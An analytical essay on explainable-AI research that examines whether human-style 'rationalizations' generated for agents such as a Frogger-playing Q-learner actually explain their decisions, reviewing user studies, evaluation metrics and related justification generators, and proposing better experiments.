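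He compares the process to inverse planning, which works backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. Bayes' rule gives it in one line:

P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) · P(m)

Here a is the action and m is a possible set of beliefs and desires. A set scores well if someone who held it would probably have taken the action (high P(a | m)) and if the set was likely to begin with (high P(m)).

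Cushman's account is a weaker defence of the frog than it first appears. In that account, someone draws a new belief from their own action, adopts it, and reasons better afterwards. A Q-table resembles a set of habits, since it stores the lessons of past rewards without any stated beliefs, and a sentence that put those lessons into words would be worth having even if the agent never "thought" it. But the frog's program doesn't adopt any new belief, so only the reader could benefit, and what the reader learns about trucks comes from the players who recorded the commentary rather than from the Q-table.

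Cushman's claim is also disputed for people. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a commentary on his article, rejects his argument that rationalization must be mostly right on average because it evolved. According to the commentary, rationalization may help in some domains but is unlikely to help in many important ones. A made-up reason for a bad habit presumably passes the habit on.

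### The double-standard argument

Another defence is that critics ask more of machines than of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) agree that transparency matters but worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and argue that AI does little worse in some respects and better in others. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for a double standard that asks more of algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

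Whichever side is right, this debate does little to support rationalization generators. Zerilli and colleagues ask how much a decision-maker should have to disclose, and one can ask for less disclosure without accepting reasons from someone who wasn't involved. A court's press officer might read the facts and verdict of each case and, without ever speaking to the judge, write up the reasons judges usually give for such verdicts. Hardly anyone would accept these as the judge's reasons, however secretive the judge was. So holding machines to the human standard would still rule out presenting the generator's sentences as the agent's reasons.

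A judge has to live with his published reasons, because lawyers in the next case will quote them back at him. That holds even if, as Nisbett and Wilson might argue, he came up with those reasons without knowing what led to his decision. The double-standard argument is more useful when a single model produces both the decision and the explanation, although we would still have to check whether the two are connected.

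### Which of these claims can user studies test?

Much of the designers' case consists of predictions that non-experts will understand rationales better than Q-values, feel more confidence and rapport, and be more willing to work with the system. Researchers can test these predictions by showing different explanations to different people and comparing the results. The predictions could fail, since some users might find the frog's explanations annoying. Testing the claim about speed only requires timing the system.

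The claim that rationales provide insight into why the agent acted is partly testable too, but ratings are the wrong way to test it. A better test would be to show people an agent's moves, with or without rationales, then change the board (by taking away a car, say) and ask them to predict the next move. Someone who has learned why the agent moves as it does should predict better. The experiment would need several agents with different policies, because people could predict a single sensible agent's moves well just by learning how to play Frogger.

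Experiments on users can't settle whether the reason a person would have given counts as an explanation of what a machine did, because that depends on what an explanation is. The 2017 paper calls rationalization "a form of explanation" but then contrasts it with explanation in the strict sense. In 2019 Ehsan and colleagues defined a rationale as an explanation that justifies an action "based on how a human would ...", and put the philosophical debate about explanation outside the scope of their paper. Readers therefore have to keep the question open when they interpret the results. A high score for "adequate justification" means that participants found the sentence a good justification for the move, and they could have given the same score if a script that ignores the board had made the move.

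## What did the user studies measure, and what did they leave untested?

Ehsan and colleagues ran one automatic test of their generators and three studies with people. They reported an accuracy score only for the automatic test, which is in the 2017 paper.

### Accuracy as agreement with the grammar

Ehsan and colleagues matched each generated sentence to the grammar sentence it most resembled. They counted the output as accurate if the rule behind that grammar sentence had also produced the test example.

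They measured resemblance with BLEU, a score that translation researchers use to compare a machine's output with a human translation. Let p_n be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference sentence. The standard version of the score is

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Two identical sentences score 1. Suppose the output is "I moved up because there was a car on my left" and the reference differs only in ending with "right". Then 10 of the 11 words match, along with 9 of the 10 pairs, 8 of the 9 triples and 7 of the 8 four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 0.89, although the sentences put the car on opposite sides. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, because if the grammar can also produce the sentence ending in "left", the output matches it perfectly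 and is assigned that sentence's rule.

The team discarded any output that scored below 0.7, to stop garbled sentences from matching a rule by accident. They don't report how many outputs they discarded or whether they counted them as errors. If they left the discarded outputs out of the total, the figures overstate how often the generator worked. When several rules tied for the best match, the team accepted the output if any of those rules was right.

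| Share of the map filled with cars or logs | Network | Majority baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The majority baseline always uses the rule that applies most often on the map, and the random baseline picks at random from the sentences the grammar can produce. The network learned much more than which reasons are common. Still, nearly a third of its sentences on the middle map matched the wrong rule.

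A score of 0.80 means that four in five sentences gave the type of reason that the grammar assigns to the situation. The grammar does not depend on any agent's policy, so the scores would have been the same if nobody had trained a program to play the game.

### Three robots that made the same moves

For the satisfaction study in the same paper, the team recruited 53 adults online and asked them to imagine living inside a protective dome, dependent on robots to fetch food packages. The robots' world was Frogger with new graphics. Three robots moved identically, but Robot A gave generated rationales, Robot B only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and Robot C displayed the agent's numerical values. Each participant watched three videos of success and three of failure, then ranked the robots by how satisfying their expressions were.

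People most often ranked A first, B second and C third. The team used a Friedman test to check whether the robots' rank totals differed more than they would if people ranked at random. They did, with a chi-square of 45.481 (p < 0.001). With 53 people and three robots, the largest possible value is 106, which would mean that everyone gave the same order. The actual value is 43% of that, so people agreed considerably but were far from unanimous. In pairwise comparisons, A beat B (p = 0.0059), and both beat C (p < 0.001).

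Some participants praised A for explaining itself and for its personality. One wrote, "I couldn't wait to see what he would say next!" Others preferred B because A "talks too much".

Since the robots moved alike, the study is a good test of whether people prefer some reason to none. It can't show whether they prefer a made-up reason to a true one, because only A gave reasons. C's numbers did come from the agent, but few people could have understood them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a later study with the same three kinds of robot and calls the numerical one a "foil". The experimenters in that study did not tell participants that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which move. If the 2017 participants had no more help than that, C's last place shows only that they disliked unlabelled numbers, and they might still have accepted accurate information in a readable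 form.

People who disliked the numbers still trusted them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers.

A separate experiment suggests that explanations can make a robot seem more charming without making it seem more skilled. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 92 people short clips of two simulated robots playing Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, in which nine small boards make up a larger one. Both robots used the same learned policy. In two of the three groups, one robot gave reasons for its moves, such as "I have blocked my opponent here". A program chose these reasons by applying 12 predefined rules to the board and the move, so they were no more connected to the policy than the frog's rationales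 are.

Participants found the explaining robots more humanlike (12.42 against 10.97 on the questionnaire, p = 0.043) and more lively, but no more competent or intelligent. They also bet on the winner after each clip. In the two groups with an explaining robot, it received 90 of the 183 bets, about half. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, and the robots' colours complicated the comparison. In the third group, where neither robot explained anything, people bet on the red one 57 times and the blue one 36 times. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 2017 ranking as evidence of confidence in the robot, which the ranking didn't measure.

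### Rating one reason at a time

In the first study in the 2019 paper, Ehsan and colleagues did ask about confidence. They showed 128 people five videos, each with a single move and three rationales for it. One was a random sentence from the corpus of players' explanations. Another, called "exemplary", was the one in the corpus that three researchers agreed was best for that move. The generator produced the third, using the focused view for half the participants and the complete view for the others.

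Participants rated every rationale by marking how far they agreed with four statements, on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements were that the rationale made them confident in the character's ability, looked as if a human had made it, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Rationales from both generators scored higher than the random sentences on all four scales, and the exemplary rationales scored higher than both. Complete-view rationales also scored higher than focused-view ones, but this comparison is less secure because people seem to have rated the sentences against each other. The group that saw the exemplary rationales beside complete-view ones rated the exemplary rationales lower than the other group did.

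Ehsan and colleagues concede that random sentences are a weak baseline, included to show that the generated ones aren't nonsense. Random sentences often mention things that aren't on the board, a mistake any viewer can see. The generator made such mistakes too. One participant complained that both the random and the focused-view rationales referred to "an object not present".

The study collected 7,680 ratings, but they covered only about 20 sentences because each generator supplied one sentence per move. Adding participants would improve the estimate of how people feel about those sentences, but would tell us little about other sentences the generators write.

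Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and their comments show what some of the scales measured. To judge understandability, some people asked themselves "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?", so they rated a rationale highly if it agreed with what they already thought. For human-likeness, one person took typing and spelling errors as a sign of a human author, while another thought that error-free text must come from a human. An error such as the misheard "laws" could therefore have raised or lowered the human-likeness score.

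The fourth statement, about understanding why the agent behaved as it did, comes closest to the paper's claim that rationales give insight into the agent's decisions. But human players had made the moves in the videos, so participants judged how well a sentence explained an agent they had never seen play. The players presumably had reasons for their moves, which the team's own recording method was designed to capture. The researchers could have tested whether the rationales were true, at least for people, by checking whether the generated reasons agreed with the players'.

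### Two minds for the same moves

In the second 2019 study, the team recruited 65 people to compare the focused and complete views, though the published tallies add up to 63. Participants preferred the complete view by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, 46 to 17 as the style they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake, and 45 to 18 for a robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong. They had to imagine the companion robot, and they were not asked to use a rationale to find a fault.

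The reasons people gave are more revealing than the tallies. One participant had more confidence in the complete-view agent because "it thinks about future steps", whereas the other "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes". Both styles of rationale accompanied the same moves, so the participant inferred this difference from the wording, with no support from how the agents played. I find this the clearest sign in either paper that rationales change what people believe about an agent.

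Another participant wrote that the styles differed mainly in the "scope of events" they took into account. Ehsan and colleagues take this as validation, because the complete-view generator receives the whole board. The comment shows that their design worked, since the participant correctly inferred what the *generator* had access to. But a reader could easily mistake that for what the agent had considered.

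The complete view may have been closer to the truth for these videos, since a human player sees the whole screen. But when paired with the Q-learner's moves, its explanations could mention things outside the agent's window. So people preferred the version that could more easily misdescribe the agent the project set out to explain.

Several participants expected to use the rationales for diagnosis. They wanted "insight into the robot's thinking processes", and one hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning" so that the robot wouldn't repeat its mistake. But a Q-table doesn't contain the reasoning given in a rationale, so there would be no such reasoning to fix. Ehsan and colleagues nevertheless suggest switching to the complete view, or a hybrid, when a robot has to communicate a failure or unexpected behaviour. The preference data support that advice only if the aim is to satisfy the user.

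### The missing false explanation

In the 2017 paper, Ehsan and colleagues proposed a useful follow-up that would add more and more error to see "how inaccurate rationalizations can be" before people lose confidence and rapport. The random sentences used in 2019 are a crude version of this, but their errors are about the board. None of the studies tested a fluent sentence that fit the board but that the experimenters knew was false about the agent.

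Adding such a condition would not have been enough, though. Participants rate what they see, a video and a sentence, and both would be the same whether or not the sentence was true of the agent, so the average ratings would be the same too. To expose the error, the experiment has to show people something else that depends on the agent's policy, such as what the agent does next.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the reader. People understand and trust models more when the models match their expectations, so past a certain point they rate an explanation higher for agreeing with their mistaken idea of the model. Herman argues that this bias can grow from one project to the next,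 because researchers publish and imitate the methods with the highest scores.

Herman doesn't test the argument with an experiment. The Frogger studies give it some support, since people valued reasons they would have given themselves, and the team then recommended the style people liked best. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, lists user satisfaction and trust among the measures of "persuasibility", which seems the right name for what most of the Frogger ratings measure.

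One of Herman's remedies is to produce the most faithful explanation first and adapt it to the reader afterwards, so that researchers can measure what the second step loses. The other is to put the reader's expectations into the training objective as a separate term:

C · Σ (y_user(x_i) − ŷ_expl(x_i))²

Here y_user(x_i) is what the user expects for input x_i, ŷ_expl(x_i) is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Because the term is explicit, a designer can see how heavily it is weighted against faithfulness. The Frogger generator is trained only on agreement with people, so it has no such weighting to adjust.

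### Do people perform better with explanations they like?

Ratings would still be useful if people gave high marks to the explanations that helped them most. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do, using pictures of food. Participants decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For half of the questions, the explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

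The 65 people who saw these explanations trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 versus 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred that version. When the advice was correct, they did about equally well with either explanation. When the advice was wrong, they were worse at catching the error with the ingredients, giving the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 63% with the similar plates. The team repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

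In another experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own. This time 62% preferred the similar plates, the reverse of the other result, and people predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%). People's preference evidently depends on the task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can follow the AI's advice without that effort. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while making their own decisions, 8 preferred the similar plates, which also suggests that paying closer attention changes the preference.

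Frogger participants only had to judge the text and write down their reasons, so they probably read it much more carefully than someone steering a robot would. This means that a 48-to-15 preference can't replace a measurement of performance. It doesn't show that the most popular Frogger rationales would be the least helpful, since plates of food and lists of ingredients are very different from sentences about trucks.

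The ratings establish that people who see identical moves prefer a robot that gives reasons to one that only announces its moves. They also establish that the generators produce sentences that suit the situation much better than random ones do, and that changing a generator's input changes its style in ways readers notice. That may be all a designer needs for a game character. Ehsan and colleagues caution that every participant encountered the system only once, so some of its appeal may have been novelty.

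### A test with two agents

An experiment could test whether rationales help people predict an agent's moves by using two agents that behave alike at first and differ later. For example, a hasty frog could move up whenever the next square is clear, while a cautious frog moves up only if the next two squares are clear and otherwise waits. Both frogs would move up on boards with two clear squares ahead.

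Each participant watches one of the frogs on a series of such boards, without being told its rule. Then the participant gets new boards on which only the nearest square is clear, and predicts whether the frog will move up or wait. Four groups would see different material during the first part:

- the moves alone
- the moves with rationales from a Frogger-style generator
- the moves with a plain sentence that reflects the frog's actual rule, such as "I went up because the next two squares were clear"
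- the moves with the sentence that belongs to the *other* frog, which is the fluent but false account that the earlier studies lacked

We can work out part of the result for the generator group in advance. Its members see the same moves and the same distribution of rationales whichever frog they have, so the share who predict "up" on a given test board, d, should be the same for both frogs apart from chance. Those watching the hasty frog are right with probability d, and those watching the cautious frog with probability 1 − d. With equal numbers watching each, the average is

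½ · d + ½ · (1 − d) = ½

The generator group therefore can't be expected to score above 50% across the two frogs, however much insight its members report. Neither can the group that sees only the moves. If the group with accurate sentences scores above 50%, people have learned something about their particular frog from those sentences. The group with swapped sentences should score below 50% if people believe what they read.

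The generator group is still worth including because nobody knows how its rationales would affect d or people's confidence. "The path in front of me was clear" might push readers towards predicting "up", which would help those with the hasty frog as much as it hurt those with the cautious one. If participants also report how sure they are, the experiment can show whether rationales make people more certain but no more accurate, an outcome that would look like a success in a rating study.

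In a second version, the frogs would also behave differently during the first part, as real agents usually do. People could then learn about the policy from the moves, and a generated rationale might help by drawing attention to the squares that matter, or it might distract them with a standard human motive. This version would fairly test the designers' claim about insight, mainly by comparing the generator group with the group that sees only moves.

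Both frogs should match people's expectations to about the same degree. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people can predict a model more easily when its decisions match their expectations. If most people assume that frogs are cautious, any sentence that encourages this assumption will appear to explain the cautious frog. A pilot study without explanations could measure how strong the assumption is.

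The closest existing experiment uses language models in place of both the frogs and the participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without an explanation of their answer to the first. Explanations the models wrote after answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 points for reasoning they wrote before answering.

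Hong and Roth then tested whether one model's reasoning helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which helps predict any competent reader's answers. Without the other models for comparison, the full 24 points could have been mistaken for insight into Llama. The frog's rationales could create the same false impression by teaching people about Frogger. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions resemble people's, so the two-frog test would still need human participants.

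It would also need another stage, given what Buçinca and colleagues found about prediction tasks. After making their predictions, participants could supervise the frog through a full game, using a button to overrule any move, and the experimenters would count how many frogs got across the river.

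## Where else have models been trained to justify decisions in human terms?

Researchers trained a network to justify how it identified birds before anyone built a generator for Frogger. Others later trained models to justify answers to questions about photographs, judgments about pairs of sentences, shopping recommendations and the actions of simulated robots. These generators differ in the human text they learned from, the information they receive about the decision, and how their designers evaluated them.

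### Naming a bird

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that identifies the bird in a photograph and gives a reason. For one photograph, it generated the explanation that the bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how a model reached its output ("Filter 2 has a high activation"), from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output ("it has red eyes"). They chose justifications because people who don't know how computer vision works may find them more useful. Like the similar argument about Q-values, this one leaves out explanations that are both readable and introspective, such as "it would have chosen another species if the eye had been brown."

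The training text described 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with five sentences for each photograph. The writers were describing the birds, and Hendricks and colleagues stress that the sentences don't explain why a bird belongs to its species. The system uses a template to put the species name and the word "because" before the generated text, and this wording is what presents the text as a reason.

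This generator receives more information about the decision than the frog's generator does. The classifier turns a photograph into 8,192 numbers, and its last layer uses them to score each species. The generator gets those numbers and the predicted species, but not the last layer's weights, which determine how much each number affects each species' score.

Training has two parts. One rewards the generator for giving high probability to the words people wrote, as in Frogger. The other rewards sentences that give the species away. In effect, training maximises

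Σ log p(w_{t+1} | w_1, …, w_t, I, C) + λ E[ p(C | w̃) ]

Here, I is the image, C is the species, w_t is the t-th word of a human description, and w̃ is a sentence sampled from the generator. p(C | w̃) is the probability that a second network assigns to the right species given only the sentence, and λ is the weight on this probability. The second part discourages sentences like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fit many species.

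But the second network has no access to the photograph or the classifier. A sentence listing the features that set a species apart earns a high reward even if the classifier recognised the bird by the water behind it.

Hendricks and colleagues also tried giving the generator the wrong species. When they labelled a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole as painted buntings, which are colourful birds, it wrote descriptions that included colours absent from the photographs. The classifier is wrong about 16% of the time, and in some of those cases the user may also get invented evidence for the wrong name.

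Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 images, with 1 as the best rank. If the versions were equally good, each would average 3. The full version ranked best, with an average of 2.78. The next best, at 2.92, received only the species name, so it wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species. With only two judges, this is weak evidence that using the photograph improved the explanation. The other measures compared the generated sentences with people's descriptions, so they didn't test what the classifier had used.

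A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), aimed to train a "critic" to evaluate explanations automatically, with an emphasis on whether the text is relevant to the image. Such a critic might detect an explanation that gives a swallow the bunting's colours, but it could not establish whether the classifier had relied on the colours that were in the image.

### Answering questions about photographs

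Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected justifications as training text because they considered descriptions unsuitable. Their VQA-X dataset has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about photographs, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" Their ACT-X dataset has 54,090 explanations of how one can tell what someone in a photograph is doing. ACT-X annotators gave reasons for an answer somebody else had supplied, since they were told the correct activity and asked to complete a sentence beginning "I can tell the person is doing (action) because".

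Training the network on explanations instead of descriptions helped. For each dataset, judges compared 1,000 generated explanations with human ones, using only cases the model had answered correctly. They rated the generated explanation at least as good as the human one 45.1% of the time on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X, compared with 34.5% and 22.9% for the same network trained on descriptions.

The explanation model receives the image, the question and the answer. It also highlights the part of the photograph that supports the answer. The answering model uses one attention map to work out the answer, and the explanation model then computes a second map, which is the one the user sees. Park and colleagues compared both maps with the regions that people had marked as evidence. On ACT-X, the answering model's map had a rank correlation of 0.01 with people's choices, and the explanation model's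 map had 0.39. On VQA-X, the figures were 0.22 and 0.34.

Park and colleagues present this as an improvement in pointing, which it is if the aim is to point where a person would. But a user who takes the highlighted region for the place the answering model looked will often be wrong, most of all on ACT-X. (An attention map is not a full account of an answer either, but the first map did at least contribute to it.)

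They also tested whether explanations help people judge if a model answered correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. Half of the model's answers were right. Participants' accuracy rose from 57.5% without an explanation to 70.0% with one on VQA-X, and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X.

This can happen without any insight into the model, because the generator writes its explanation to fit the model's answer and so reveals that answer. In one example, a man is painting the inside of a house and the model's answer is "vacuuming". The explanation says he is "pushing a vacuum cleaner", so anyone who knows the correct answer can tell that the model got it wrong. Printing the model's answer would have worked even better, without explaining anything.

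Park and colleagues describe what they built as "a third-person, post-hoc rationalization type of explanation", like one person's account of why another acted. They grant that justifications wouldn't necessarily help an engineer debug a system. In their view, working out why someone would call a picture a calico cat is a basic problem for AI in its own right. That is a good reason to study justification, but it doesn't make the result an explanation of the classifier.

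### Sentence pairs and common sense

The best-known collection of human justifications in text classification is e-SNLI, which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in 2018. It adds explanations to a dataset of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If a man is playing guitar on a stage in the first sentence and asleep in the second, the label is "contradiction", and a suitable explanation is that nobody plays guitar while asleep. Crowdworkers could see the correct label when they wrote the explanations.

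One of the models that Camburu and colleagues trained is a single network that encodes the two sentences, predicts the label, and then writes an explanation that starts from the label. The explanation and the label draw on the same encoding, but the training rewards the explanation only for matching the crowdworkers' words. The explanation can therefore depend on parts of the encoding that had no effect on the label.

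Camburu and colleagues found BLEU of little use for judging the generated explanations, because they scored about as well against human explanations as human explanations did against each other. So they graded a sample by hand, passing an explanation if it was a correct argument for the label. A network can produce such an argument even if it reached the label in some other way.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, did something similar for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, using their Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E) dataset. In their main setting, a language model writes an explanation first, and a second model uses it to choose an answer. In the other setting, which they call rationalization, the language model is given both the question and the answer, and then explains the answer. This matches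 the Frogger design, with the question replacing the board and the answer replacing the move. They acknowledge that these explanations can't count as common-sense reasoning, since the model already has the answer, and offer them as a way to make the model more accessible.

A large language model can now write such explanations without either dataset. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explain each label. He then trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. These classifiers score each word for or against a label by multiplying the word's weight by a measure of how prominent it is in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations included more of the words that counted for the label and fewer of those that counted against it. When it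 was wrong, they included many more of the words that counted against the label.

The asymmetry doesn't show whether the explanations track evidence in the text, as Patil suggests, or are made up afterwards. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels a review as negative and DeepSeek-R1 labels it positive. The words that count against "negative" are the complimentary ones, and anybody defending "positive" would quote them. A pure rationalization generator would therefore produce the same asymmetry. Patil cautions that his measure compares explanations with an outside standard and doesn't test whether they are faithful to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

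### Recommendations in the words of customers

Online shops have many human-written justifications in their customer reviews. Ni, Li and McAuley used these in *Justifying Recommendations using Distantly-Labeled Reviews and Fine-Grained Aspects* (2019). Much of a typical review doesn't give a reason to buy, so they trained a classifier to find the passages that do, and then trained generators on those passages. One generator takes passages from the customer's earlier reviews and from earlier reviews of the product, and writes a new passage to accompany a recommendation. They measured how much its output overlapped with real reviews and how varied it was, and asked people to rate it.

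A review explains why a customer liked something, but not why a site recommends it. Suppose a site ranks a restaurant first for you because it pays a higher commission. A generator trained on reviews could generate the explanation that the tacos are excellent, which may well be true. It would generate the same explanation if the site had ranked the restaurant by your past orders.

In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Bilgic and Mooney had already proposed a better test of an explanation than whether people like it. They distinguished promotion, which gets a customer to try an item, from satisfaction, which helps the customer judge the item accurately. Participants rated a book from the explanation alone, then again after looking at the book itself. If an explanation serves satisfaction, the two ratings should agree. A chart of similar customers' ratings led participants to overestimate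 the book. Explanations based on the book's content, or on the participant's past ratings that had influenced the recommendation, did better.

None of these explanations came from a model trained on human justifications, but the test suits such models well. It can show that a reader's first impression was wrong, which the Frogger ratings could not. But it checks the reader's estimate of the book, so it would not expose the commission, since a diner who enjoys the tacos has no reason to revise their estimate.

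### Language models that narrate other systems

The large body of text used to pretrain a language model contains many human justifications, so a general model can narrate a robot's choices without a think-aloud corpus. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the errors in such narration and tied the explanations to the agent. They also distinguish their aim from that of e-SNLI and CoS-E, whose explanations concern the input and general knowledge rather than the behaviour of a particular model.

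Their agents work in a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, who may be under the rubble. The agents follow one of three strategies: deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, explore every room first, or walk a fixed route and ignore everything.

The method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a room contains rubble, and ends in an action. The training also uses states that the tree itself reaches, so that small mistakes don't carry it into situations it has never practised.
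2. For the move in question, follow the tree from top to bottom and record the questions and answers along the way.
3. Put this path into a prompt for GPT-4, with a description of the site and some examples, and ask why the agent made the move.

The explanation does depend on the agent, because two agents with different habits will usually get different trees. Their paths can then differ even where they make the same move, whereas the Frogger generator has to treat them alike there. But the tree reflects only behaviour, so two agents that always act alike get the same tree, however differently they work inside. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the project, describes the path as containing rules the agent "may have reasoned with", since the tree only approximates the agent's reasoning.

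Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on ambiguous states, in which an exploring agent and a rescuing agent would make the same move now but different moves next. They checked by hand whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy, using 20 cases per strategy.

| What GPT-4 received | Rescuing agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| The state and the move | 70% | 0% |
| The move and examples of what the agent did in various states | 60% | 0% |
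| The move and the path through the tree | 90% | 90% |

The first row is a modern version of the Frogger generator, and it fails as the two-frog calculation predicts. GPT-4 tended to assume that both agents were putting the rescue first. Human participants often made the same assumption. The path corrected this assumption, but it was much worse at identifying an exploring agent's exact goal (35%).

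The results for the agent with the fixed route show that good predictions don't guarantee a correct explanation, which complicates judging explanations by prediction. GPT-4 predicted this agent's next move 65% of the time when given examples of past moves, compared with 40% when given the path. But it identified the agent's strategy in only 5% of cases with the examples, compared with 80% with the path. With the examples, it detected that the agent kept moving north and south but didn't identify the reason.

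Because the explainer is a language model, users can ask it questions. In one exchange, a user asks why the medic didn't consider a victim in a certain room. GPT-4 answers that the path doesn't mention this victim, so the medic may not have considered them, which could be a flaw in how the medic makes decisions.

Forty people favoured the explanations based on the path over those based on examples, and they didn't prefer a human expert's. About half of the explanations based on examples contained a false fact or faulty reasoning. Less encouragingly, these errors made no significant difference to which explanation people chose.

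#### What the 2025 follow-up found

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, which the Frogger participants never did. These participants didn't know the agent's strategy, and they predicted once without an explanation and again with one.

Explanations based on the path multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation, enough to raise an even chance to 80%. They were about as useful as a human expert's. Compared with explanations based on examples, they multiplied the odds by about 14. If both figures come from one regression, as the description of the analysis suggests, people did worse with the explanations based on examples than with none, apparently because fluent sentences about the wrong strategy misled them.

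Yet the participants didn't significantly prefer the explanations that helped them. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could be right for some other agent. Participants also couldn't reliably detect invented facts. This is stronger evidence than the food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues that how much people like an explanation can differ from how much it helps them, because these explanations were sentences about an agent's moves.

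The result is limited because the participants were university students and the agents followed hand-written rules. The rules gave the researchers a known truth to compare with, but such agents are probably the easiest kind for a decision tree to imitate. The method also needs the state as a list of features, so it can't yet work from camera images.

Zhang and colleagues also concede that nothing guarantees their explanations match the agent's actual decision process. They reply that people use rough mental models to predict what other people, pets and robots will do, and that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. This defence is stronger than the one for Frogger because they measured usefulness. It is weakest in situations unlike those in the tree's training, where the tree may not match the agent's decisions and an operator most needs an explanation.

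TalkToAgent needs no imitation, because its tools analyse the policy itself. Kim and colleagues tested it on a controller for four connected water tanks. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 picked the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 sample questions. The researchers assessed the explanations only by discussing examples, so we don't know how often the explanations match what the tools found.

| Generator | Human text | What it receives about the decision | How its designers judged it |
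|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Hendricks and colleagues) | Descriptions of birds | The classifier's image features and predicted species | Overlap with descriptions, ranking by two bird watchers |
| Photographs (Park and colleagues) | Justifications of correct answers | Image, question and predicted answer | Overlap, comparison with human explanations, guesses about whether the model was right |
| e-SNLI | Justifications of correct labels | Shared encoding of the sentences, predicted label | Overlap, marking by hand |
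| CoS-E, answer first | Justifications of correct answers | Question and answer | Mainly tested in the other order, by whether explanations improved answers |
| Recommendations (Ni and colleagues) | Customers' reviews | Past passages by the customer and about the product | Overlap, variety, readers' ratings |
| Simulated rescue (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining text | Path through a tree that imitates the agent | Marking by hand, readers' preferences and predictions |

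### When ratings become the training signal

All the generators in the table learned mainly by imitating human text. A designer can also train on readers' opinions of the output, which changes the training objective.

An ideal imitator gives each reason as often as people do. Suppose again that 70% of players in some situation talk about getting away from a car, 20% about lining up with a gap, and 10% about something else. Now add a filter that discards explanations readers would reject. If A(u, c) is the chance that a reader accepts explanation u in situation c, the generator's new distribution is

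p_new(u | c) = p(u | c) · A(u, c) / Σ_v p(v | c) · A(v, c)

If readers accept the three kinds of reason 60%, 90% and 20% of the time, the shares become about 68%, 29% and 3%. Reinforcement learning can shift them much further. If it maximises acceptance without any constraint, the generator mentions the gap every time, because readers accept that reason most often. The agent's Q-values still have no effect, since the readers don't have them either.

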